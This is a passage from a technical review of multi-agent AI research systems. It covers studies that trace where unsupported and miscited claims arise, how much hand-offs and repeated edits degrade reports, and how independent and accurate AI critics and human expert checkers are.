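| Readability | 47.95 | 46.61 |
| Overall | 45.16 | 45.00 |

PTAH's insight score was slightly higher, although it should have fallen the most if linked evidence suppressed synthesis. PTAH covered slightly less material, as one would expect if some of it never made it into the packages. But the differences are small, and PTAH also adds images and revises its reports several times, so the effect of the linked evidence remains unclear. On another benchmark, DeepConsult, PTAH averaged 16.18, compared with 7.35 for WebThinker.

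Conclusions that survive can still go further than their evidence. A hand audit of five papers by *ScientistCrew* found five overreaching sentences, even though every claim had a ledger entry. The developers then wrote rules to limit such claims and reported an improvement, but they tested the rules on the same sentences that had prompted them. They say the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

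## Where unsupported claims enter a report

The three views differ on where reports go wrong. If claims lose their support in hand-offs between agents, one agent should do the whole job. If the writer makes mistakes while drafting, a critic should compare the draft with the sources. If the facts are right but the links to their sources are lost along the way, the system should record each link early and preserve it. Errors can also begin in the search, before any of these remedies applies.

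Most evaluations compare only the finished report with its sources, which shows which sentences lack support but not which agent was responsible. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for identifying the responsible agent.

### Testing a sentence against its agent's inputs

The method judges each agent only by what it received. It takes the inputs to be true and correctly cited, so an agent that accurately repeats another agent's mistake passes. The agent must not add anything its inputs do not support, and it must carry over their citations. For a sentence s, the test has five steps, with GPT-5 mini making the judgments:

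1. The model copies out all passages in the agent's inputs that support s. Code confirms that the passages appear there word for word. If the inputs support s only in part or not at all, s is a hallucination.
2. The model works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may be in a nearby sentence.
3. The model sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the others no longer establish s, the error is uncited input reliance.
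4. The model identifies the citations that belong to s. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. The model keeps only the passages whose citations all appear among those of s. If these do not establish s, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise s is correct.

Let P be all the supporting passages, P₁ those with citations, and P₂ those whose citations s also has. A correct sentence satisfies

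φ(P, s) = φ(P₁, s) = φ(P₂, s) = 1,

and the first of these to equal 0 determines the type of error. (Uncited output is the special case in which s has no citations, so P₂ is empty.) The table gives an example of each type from AI-Q's orchestrator.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safe food included two details that none of the inputs supported |
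| Uncited input reliance | A sentence about how some investment models show which data they attended to relied on a researcher's note that had no citation |
| Uncited output | A paraphrase of Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders left out the link to the letter, which the researcher's note had included |
| Insufficient citations | Figures on how central banks invest their reserves came from one World Bank document, but the sentence cited another |

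The last step is stricter than a reader would be. If a note cites two pages for the same fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, the sentence can fail even though the remaining page supports it. An agent's error rate on this test is therefore not the same as the share of its sentences that a reader couldn't verify.

### Following a sentence back to its origin

To find where an error in a finished report began, Hirsch and colleagues first look for sentences that need a citation but aren't supported by the pages they cite. They check the copies that the system retrieved, so agents aren't blamed when a page has since changed or disappeared. They then test each unsupported sentence against the inputs of the agent that wrote the report, and attribute the error to that agent if the inputs don't support the sentence. Otherwise, they trace the supporting passages to the agents that produced them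 and test those passages in the same way, until they find an error or reach an original page.

One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to feed data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases. The sentence had three links, all to real pages about the Space Force's work in this area, but the pages did not mention the plan. The trace went as follows:

1. The orchestrator's sentence matched a researcher's note and had kept its citations, so the orchestrator passed.
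2. The researcher's note restated a summary from the search tool and cited the pages that the tool had supplied, so the researcher passed too.
3. The search tool had written its summary from several retrieved pages, and none of them contained the plan. The method recorded a hallucination by the search tool.

A critic that compared the report with the researcher's notes would have approved this sentence. It would have had to open the pages, as DeepVerifier does, to find the mistake.

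To check the automatic labels, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence independently, and a third settled any disagreement. The method gave exactly the same label as the students 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The students agreed with each other only somewhat better, with a kappa of 0.71. The method and the students also chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

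That is good enough to detect large differences between agents, but not differences of a few points. Tracing also becomes less reliable the further back it goes, because each step depends on finding the right passage. If each step were right 75% of the time and the mistakes were independent, two steps would both be right only 56% of the time. The students did not check any sentences from the other two systems.

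### Which agents make the errors

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent per task, or roughly 200 in total for most agents. For snippets, they instead checked whether the original page supported the whole snippet or whether extracting it had removed necessary context.

The table combines these error rates with the tracing results. The percentage after each system's name is its citation recall. The planner's rate does not count missing citations as errors, because AI-Q's plans omit citations by design.

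| System | Agent | Model | Sentences or snippets with an error | Share of final errors that began here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (58.7%) | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Search tool's summaries | Tavily | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Search tool's snippets | Tavily | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent (28.5%) | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
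| | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Searcher's summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Searcher's snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit (7.1%) | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Page summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents did best when they worked on one page at a time. MS-Agent's searcher summarises pages separately and made errors in 0.9% of its sentences, while the search tool in AI-Q summarises up to three pages together and made errors in 62.0%. Combining sources seems much harder than summarising one, though the two tools also run on different models.

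AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Both are possible because the researcher's 70.8% error rate covers everything in its notes, much of which never reaches the report, while the orchestrator writes every sentence the reader sees. About 41 of every 100 report sentences that need a citation lack support. If the errors Hirsch and colleagues traced are typical, about 35 of those 41 began with the orchestrator and six with a researcher.

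The tracing rule also shifts blame towards the orchestrator, because tracing stops at the first failing agent it reaches. Suppose a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without the citation. The method records an uncited output by the orchestrator and never checks the researcher's note, but the figure would still be unsupported if the citation were restored. Some of the errors counted against the orchestrator may therefore hide earlier errors by researchers.

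Every traced error in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit began with an agent that worked on the final text. (In MS-Agent, the reporter drafts the text and the orchestrator edits it.) This is good evidence that a critic should check the finished report, as in Microsoft's Critique, and not only the claims that go into it, as in /deep-research.

The types of error are a reason to tie claims to passages. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, as did 99% of those by MS-Agent's. In these cases the agent had support for its sentence but lost the link or gave an incomplete one. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the internal identifiers of its notes, which mean nothing to a reader. Each note lists its sources, so ordinary code could have replaced the identifiers with web addresses, much as the system by Câmara and colleagues does. AI-Q's source registry does not store such links.

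The remaining 30% of errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were hallucinations, some of which support the case for a single agent. The orchestrator's sentence about Japanese consumers included details that were missing from its inputs. The page it cited discusses some of these details, which Hirsch and colleagues suspect came from the model's existing knowledge. An agent that had read the page could have taken them from there.

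### Role or model

Differences between roles in the table may partly reflect the strength of the models used. AI-Q runs its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 but its researcher on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B, and MS-Agent also gives its orchestrator the strongest model. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher and 31% of those by its orchestrator. For MS-Agent, the shares were 92% and zero. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and most of its errors at every stage are hallucinations. In its final reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it.

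Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability is the more likely explanation for the types of error, but say they did not test this. A proper test would run the same system with the same model in every role. AI-Q's researcher might make far fewer errors if it ran on GPT-5.2, and handing work to it would then seem much less dangerous.

Some comparisons within systems suggest that an agent's role also affects how often it makes errors. TrajectoryKit's model made errors in 14.9% of its sentences when it summarised single pages, 50.0% when it acted as researcher and 92.5% when it wrote the report. MS-Agent's researcher and reporter both run on GPT-5 mini, and the reporter did worse. The model cannot explain these differences because it is the same within each comparison. They may come from the greater number of sources that agents combine at later stages, although the rules for assigning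 citations also varied between agents.

### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then changed AI-Q in two ways and tested each change separately on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. One change replaced the researchers' notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited, because snippets had proved far more reliable. The other added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions, after an existing instruction to give a best-effort analysis when searches returned too little. That existing instruction may have encouraged the orchestrator to write without sources.

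| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without a visible loss of quality. Hirsch and colleagues call the gains substantial, but the gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors (the figures after ±). The published averages therefore don't rule out chance as the cause of these gains, though a question-by-question comparison might show a clearer effect. The rise in precision with snippets is somewhat more convincing.

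Replacing the notes raised recall only as much as adding a single instruction did, and about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support. This suggests that distorted notes were not the main cause of unsupported sentences. The reports were still equally good, so the orchestrator apparently did not need the researchers' synthesis, which gives the third view some support.

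The added instruction also changed the kinds of errors the orchestrator made. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors grew from 22% to 47%. The orchestrator apparently cited something more often but still often did not cite enough. Its share of final errors fell to 77.0%, while the researcher's rose to 23.0%. Fixing the orchestrator's errors may have exposed some of the researcher's, although the researcher's share would rise anyway if the orchestrator made fewer errors.

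### What hand-offs lose

Tracing finds unsupported sentences, but a hand-off can also lose a fact without producing an unsupported sentence. To measure such losses, an experimenter has to know what the first agent should have passed on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) introduces 56 small text games with hidden rules for this purpose. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents that received them almost always succeeded.

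In the basic experiment, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Each agent saw only the previous note and its own round. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered everything. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had reached roughly the level a single agent reached after two and a half to four rounds.

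Two further versions showed where the loss came from. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in the later rounds, on the ten games where its chain had lost most:

| What the next player had | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A short note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A short note, written from the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all rounds (a single agent) | 4.24 |

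A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round. Compressing the record into a short note lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures come from the games with the largest losses, which probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Across all 56 games, giving the writer the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%.

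This supports Cognition's original advice to share full records instead of messages, but weakens the case for keeping all the work in one agent. A team can avoid much of the loss if whoever writes a summary can read the original material. In AI-Q, the search tool instead summarised pages, the researcher summarised those summaries, and the orchestrator wrote from the researcher's notes.

Instructions to the note-writers helped little. Liu asked them to revise the old note, record evidence, or keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these worked nearly as well as providing the full record. In AI-Q, an instruction worked about as well as better inputs. This difference makes sense because an instruction can make an orchestrator more careful to include citations it already has, but it can't restore a fact that an earlier agent left out.

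Liu's games required players to discover rules over several rounds, whereas a researcher can often copy a fact from a single page. Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted losses in software projects where an orchestrator had to pass specifications to a coding agent. In 29 of 292 projects (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Among the compliance-checking projects, those with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, and the rest 0.44. The count is a minimum because it includes only losses that are easy to detect in the code.

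Hand-offs between agents can still work better than giving one agent a very long context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* tested this on a task of reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time. The researchers measured the losses from long contexts and from hand-offs separately, then predicted that a team of agents taking five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten steps. The team did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. The experiment used one model and did not test fewer than 20 steps, so it did not establish the number of steps at which the team starts to do better.

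Another option is to remove the hand-off between researcher and writer. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system in which each researcher receives the plan for the whole report and writes one section, citing evidence it gathered. Code joins the sections, a global editor looks for repetition and conflicts, and local editors revise individual sections using only facts and citations already in the draft. The system had an average score of 63.91 on development tasks from two benchmarks, compared with 62.07 when one researcher wrote the whole report from the same plan. The difference is small, and the team did not measure whether the cited pages supported the claims. Because each researcher writes from its own evidence, the design keeps much of what advocates of a single agent value while dividing the work.

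### What repeated rewriting changes

Text can deteriorate even when no agent summarises it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that meaning drifted when models repeatedly processed their own output, mainly in chains of translations. Using more restrictive instructions and making sampling less random reduced the drift.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, studied the same problem in editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked them to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by category and then merge them again in date order. Error-free edits would restore the original document, so any difference is damage. After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

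The damage came mostly from a few serious mistakes. Pairs of edits that lowered a document's score by ten points or more accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while some other pairs left the document almost intact. With the best models, the content was more often wrong than missing. That is worrying for cited reports, since a changed number next to an unchanged link still looks well sourced. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT-5.4 preserved about 91% of documents of 1,000 tokens but only about 60% of those of 10,000.

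Every edit began in a new session with the complete document, so short notes cannot have caused the damage. A research agent that works alone may face the same risk when it revises a long draft, although it could still have the sources in its context. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator replaces its whole draft at every revision, so the model could alter sentences that were already correct. Laban and colleagues did not study research reports, and their tasks required more drastic restructuring than most revisions do. Their results are still a good reason to check the final version of a report, even if a critic has approved an earlier one.

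### What begins in the search

Some errors begin with what the search gives the writer. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) varied how much of each source a small model received while writing a literature review. The model, which has 4 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, wrote reviews for 63 research questions, using either papers its search had found or the papers human authors had cited on the same question.

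Sources supported a larger share of the claims citing them when the model saw the first 1,500 characters of each paper instead of the first 400. The share rose from 45% to 58% with papers from the search and from 37% to 58% with the human authors' papers. Most of the improvement came by 800 characters, and a second automatic judge confirmed the increase. The first few hundred characters usually contain the title and abstract, so the longer excerpts may have helped by reaching a more informative part of the paper as well as by providing more text.

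The reviews cited about 40% of the papers that the human authors had cited, regardless of how much of each paper the model was given. The model's search had found only 43% of those papers. Chaganti also tried repairing the finished reviews by dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. A larger share of the remaining claims then had support, but the reviews included fewer of the human authors' citations.

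Chaganti showed the writer more of each source rather than more sources, so these results need not conflict with the decline that Onweller and colleagues saw with more searching. They also fit Onweller and colleagues' conclusion that developers should favour understanding sources well over finding more of them. However, a model this small may behave quite differently from the best current ones, and even its best reviews left 42% of the cited claims unsupported.

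In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) attributed more of the failures to early work. They reconstructed the plans, searches and intermediate summaries of six research agents, mostly from what the products display to users, and looked for mistakes that led to later ones. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these initial mistakes came in the first third of the run. An open-source agent from Salesforce made more of its errors late.

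This contradicts Hirsch and colleagues less than it seems to. The 57% counts only mistakes that led to others, and an early mistake has more chances to do that than one made near the end. Zhan and colleagues also chose 100 questions on which agents were especially likely to hallucinate. Finally, the two studies tested different systems, so Google's and OpenAI's agents may really go wrong earlier than AI-Q.

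Zhan and colleagues also found that the agents relied heavily on the pages they retrieved first and made less use of later ones, even when the later pages were more relevant. The agents were also more likely to ignore a point that few pages made than one that many pages repeated, even when both were about equally relevant. A report can therefore leave out the best evidence while every sentence in it follows from its cited source. Tracing back from unsupported sentences, as Hirsch and colleagues do, cannot detect this omission.

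## Whether the critic repeats the writer's mistakes

A critic is useful only if it catches mistakes that the writer missed. Suppose a writer dates the end of the CMA's Amazon case to February 2024 because its model picked up that date in training. A critic running on the same model may have picked up the same date and approve the sentence. Developers can make a critic differ from the writer in four ways:

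- A different prompt tells the model to look for faults.
- A fresh context leaves out the conversation and reasoning behind the claim.
- A different model has other training, and often another company behind it.
- Fresh access to the source lets the critic read the cited page itself.

Most systems combine several of these. The skeptics in /deep-research, for example, have their own prompts and contexts, and Microsoft's Critique also switches to another company's model. The evidence is strongest for access to the source, mixed for a different model, and limited for a fresh context. There is little evidence that a different prompt helps much by itself.

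### Three votes with shared blind spots

Independence matters most when several critics vote, as in /deep-research, which removes a claim if at least two of three critics refute it. If each critic misses 20% of false claims and they err independently, 10.4% of false claims survive the vote. If all three miss the same claims, 20% survive, the same as with one critic.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence establishes the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. This is essentially an entailment test. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

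n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes. In the example above, two simple models of how such errors coincide put the share of surviving false claims at about 14% and 17%.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" are a matter of opinion. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

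Voting can also be less accurate than the best model alone. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best member on this test and worse on two similar ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

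The mistakes of three copies of one model probably overlap at least as much as those of models from different companies. The skeptics in /deep-research have one advantage over Kohli's judges, since each can run its own web search and may find different evidence.

### Different roles on one model

The easiest way to make a critic different from the writer is to give it another role. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tested this with VerifyAgent, which checks research hypotheses against published papers and runs every role on one model, DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. The system searches for papers, lists claims that bear on the hypothesis, and marks each as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Every supported claim needs a 120-character quotation from a paper's abstract.

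An advocate then looks for evidence that would let the system mark more claims as supported, a skeptic looks for caveats and contrary results, and an arbitrator decides. The advocate and the skeptic work without seeing each other's arguments. If their claims are too similar, the system makes them try again and forbids each to repeat the other.

Eze ran VerifyAgent on 40 hypotheses about language models and compared it with a debate between identically prompted agents and with a single model that criticised its own work.

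| Measure | VerifyAgent | Debate with identical prompts | Single self-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two roles' claims | 0.852 | 0.918 | – |
| Claims marked as contested | 22.0% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 21.7% | – | 25.9% |

The roles did diverge more, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But this was to be expected, because the system gives the roles opposing instructions and has a rule against similar claims. VerifyAgent also contested more claims than the debate with identical prompts, but only slightly more than the single self-critic. Eze had no set of correct verdicts to compare against, so it is unknown whether the additional claims deserved to be contested.

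The fall in hallucination from 25.9% to 21.7% could easily be chance (p = 0.61). It comes from only 38 runs of VerifyAgent and 34 of the self-critic. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 12, so the roles might remove four fifths of the hallucinations or increase them by nearly half. With results this variable, a similar comparison would need roughly 1,100 hypotheses per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

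The measure is also rough. Eze counted hallucinations with a small entailment model that read only the 120-character quotation, which is often too short to establish a claim that the paper supports. The experiment tested little debate, because VerifyAgent stopped after an average of 1.05 rounds. The system asks the user questions between rounds, but in the experiment the only reply was that there was no further context.

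The experiment can show that opposing instructions make one model produce more varied arguments, but not whether the variety leads to better verdicts. Both systems used the same model and worked from retrieved papers, so it also cannot show what a different model or access to the source would add. Eze names panels of different models as an important untested alternative.

Kohli's results give another reason to doubt that changing the prompt helps. Rewording the instructions left the panel's worth almost unchanged, at 2.15 to 2.18 votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. However, all nine judges received the same new wording each time, so Kohli did not test whether giving each judge different instructions would make their errors less alike.

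### Looking again, and looking afresh

A model that reviews its own answer has the same training, context and evidence as before, and in 2023 such reviews often made answers worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements partly because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine separate answers. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and others also concluded that the literature often overstated self-correction.

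Newer models do better, but the improvement depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. On logic problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, reviewing their own answers removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%.

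Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, but their results suggest that a critic of reports needs access to the sources. For example, a critic can easily check the date of closure against the CMA's page, but checking it without the page is much like answering an exam question again.

Part of the difficulty is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured the difference as

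blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error but 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, had small or negative blind spots. They learn from examples full of corrections, and Tsui found that training an ordinary model on such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

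These figures come from errors that Tsui inserted. When models saw their own errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is still a gain, because they had corrected none of these errors in their own answers. But if they missed the rest because they lacked knowledge, a fresh context cannot supply it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real.

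| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| A fresh session with only the finished piece | 28.6% |
| The original session | 27.1% |
| A fresh session with the piece and the original request | 23.8% |
| The original session, reviewing for a second time | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh session was significantly better only than the second review in the original session. An earlier version of the study reported wider advantages, but Song withdrew those claims after excluding a run whose records could not be verified and finding that the advantages held in only one of three runs. The reviews in fresh sessions were in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected the scores.

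The experiment supports a fresh context less strongly than Cognition's experience with its code reviewer suggests. If a system reviews its work twice, the second review should probably start in a fresh session, but the experiment does not show that a review in a fresh session is better than a single review in the original one. Even in the best condition, the reviewer missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

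### A different model

Using a different model as the critic may help avoid shared mistakes, but how much it helps depends on how different the models' mistakes are. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends using a different model whenever a model has to judge an agent's work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. Errors also coincided more often between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Developers want accurate models for both writer and critic, but such models are the most likely to share mistakes.

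Different models also make similar errors in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some difference remains, however, and critics can benefit from it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models check answers to nine sets of questions. They measured the benefit as

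gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

Checking gains 15 percentage points if 60% of a model's answers are right and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from related models, and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Models with stronger reasoning training were worse at checking their own answers but better at checking answers from other families.

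Kohli found that the company mattered much less. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs had judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar (0.60). A panel with one judge from each company was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel.

Lu and colleagues tested whether a checker accepts another model's wrong answer, while Kohli tested whether judges make the same mistakes when they read the same text. Lu and colleagues used open models of very different sizes, and Kohli used mostly large models of similar ability. Both results are consistent with choosing a critic by testing whether its mistakes differ from the writer's, since the company that made a model is a poor guide to that.

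A critic might also be lenient towards a text because the critic wrote it, as Anthropic noted of Claude. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias, which is easy to confuse with shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, in some cases especially those from the same company. In their experiment, a judge marked an answer as right if it matched the judge's own, so shared errors were enough to produce the effect.

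More recent evidence on favouritism is less clear. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for text written by models but had no detectable extra preference for their own. If that also holds for critics of reports, another company's model may be just as lenient as the writer's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or someone else's can bias the verdict in either direction, so it seems sensible not to tell a critic which model wrote the report.

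### Going back to the source

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped little with factual questions, because a checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the model that answered. But their checkers had no sources. A critic that has the cited page can read the timetable to find the date the CMA closed its case, without having to know it already.

The best evidence for this is the DeepVerifier test, in which source checking raised the number of wrong answers caught from 6 to 30 with the same model. It is a single test with only 90 answers, but none of the studies of prompts, contexts or models found nearly as large an improvement on factual questions.

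Song's own paper shows what a reviewer can miss when it checks only the text. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. Another session, focused on the references, then found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Song suspects that models tend not to question references because they cannot verify them without outside tools. The narrower task clearly mattered too, which slightly supports using a different prompt.

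A critic may not rely on a source even when it has one. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one that contradicted what the model had learned. A judge that followed its instructions would have graded equally accurately with either reference. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points on three sets of questions. The difference almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own belief, so the models could do the task but relied more on their memory than on the reference.

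Most of these mistakes were rejections of answers that matched the replaced reference. A critic of reports would make the equivalent mistake if it rejected a claim supported by the cited page because the claim conflicted with what the model learned in training. GPT-5, a newer model, largely avoided the problem, losing at most 2.8 points. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may return in stronger models, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between text and memory, but the paper's examples of biased judging come from GPT-4o.

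A critic with access to the sources can still misread them. Kohli's judges had the complete text and still made many of the same errors. If a writer concludes too much from an ambiguous sentence on the CMA's page, a critic reading the same sentence may do the same. Using a different model as the critic might help, but only if it tends to misread different sentences.

### The missing experiment

No published study has varied both the critic's model and its access to the source while keeping everything else the same. Lu and colleagues varied the model but gave the critic no sources. The DeepVerifier test varied source checking but used the same model throughout. Microsoft's comparison for Critique changed the model, the instructions and the number of passes all at once.

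A suitable experiment would start with reports by two models, A and B. People would read the cited pages and decide whether they support each claim. Each model would then check the claims in both sets of reports, once with only the report and once with the cited pages as well. All the critics would have the same prompt, a fresh context and the same budget.

Let M(c, w) be the share of unsupported claims by writer w that critic c misses. The additional misses that come from checking one's own model's work are

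D = ½ [M(A, A) + M(B, B) − M(A, B) − M(B, A)].

Both models need to be tested in both roles because B may be the better critic, missing fewer unsupported claims in both models' reports. The formula cancels out this advantage. Suppose A misses 30% of the unsupported claims in its own reports and 24% in B's, while B misses 20% in its own and 18% in A's. Then D is 4 percentage points, even though B is the better critic of both sets. The researchers would also have to count the supported claims that each critic rejects, because a critic that rejected every claim would miss no unsupported ones.

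Developers need to know the value of D with the cited pages. If it is close to zero, a critic on the writer's own model would do as well as an equally capable one from another company, as long as it reads the sources. If it remains large, each model misreads pages in its own way, and the additional model would be worth having. Running each critic three times would also show how often it misses the same errors, and so whether three votes from one model are worth much more than one.

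## How accurately critics judge claims

Tests of critics usually rely on people to decide which claims are supported. People make mistakes, especially with long technical reports, so a critic can be marked wrong when it is right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often experts are right before using their verdicts to grade critics.

### How often experts are right

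The experts were PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, and each had published as a first author. They wrote research questions in their specialities, and three research agents wrote reports to answer them. Each expert then chose one report from each agent to check.

A hard claim can take hours to check, so the researchers sampled only about 40 claims per report. They favoured claims that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful, so the sampled claims are harder on average than those in the full reports. Each claim is a whole sentence, and one wrong detail makes it unsupported. Unlike an entailment test, which checks a claim only against its cited source, this standard allows evidence from anywhere in the research literature.

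The researchers hid 143 claims among these whose answers they already knew. They made 120 by planting errors in real sentences. For example, they changed a gene's frequency in one sentence from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300, and in another they swapped the findings of two papers. The other 23 were narrow claims whose citations a model and a person had both confirmed. The experts knew that the task contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

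Working alone, the experts correctly judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Since only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they accepted. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%, but the experts did not know that most were false.

### Letting critics challenge the labels

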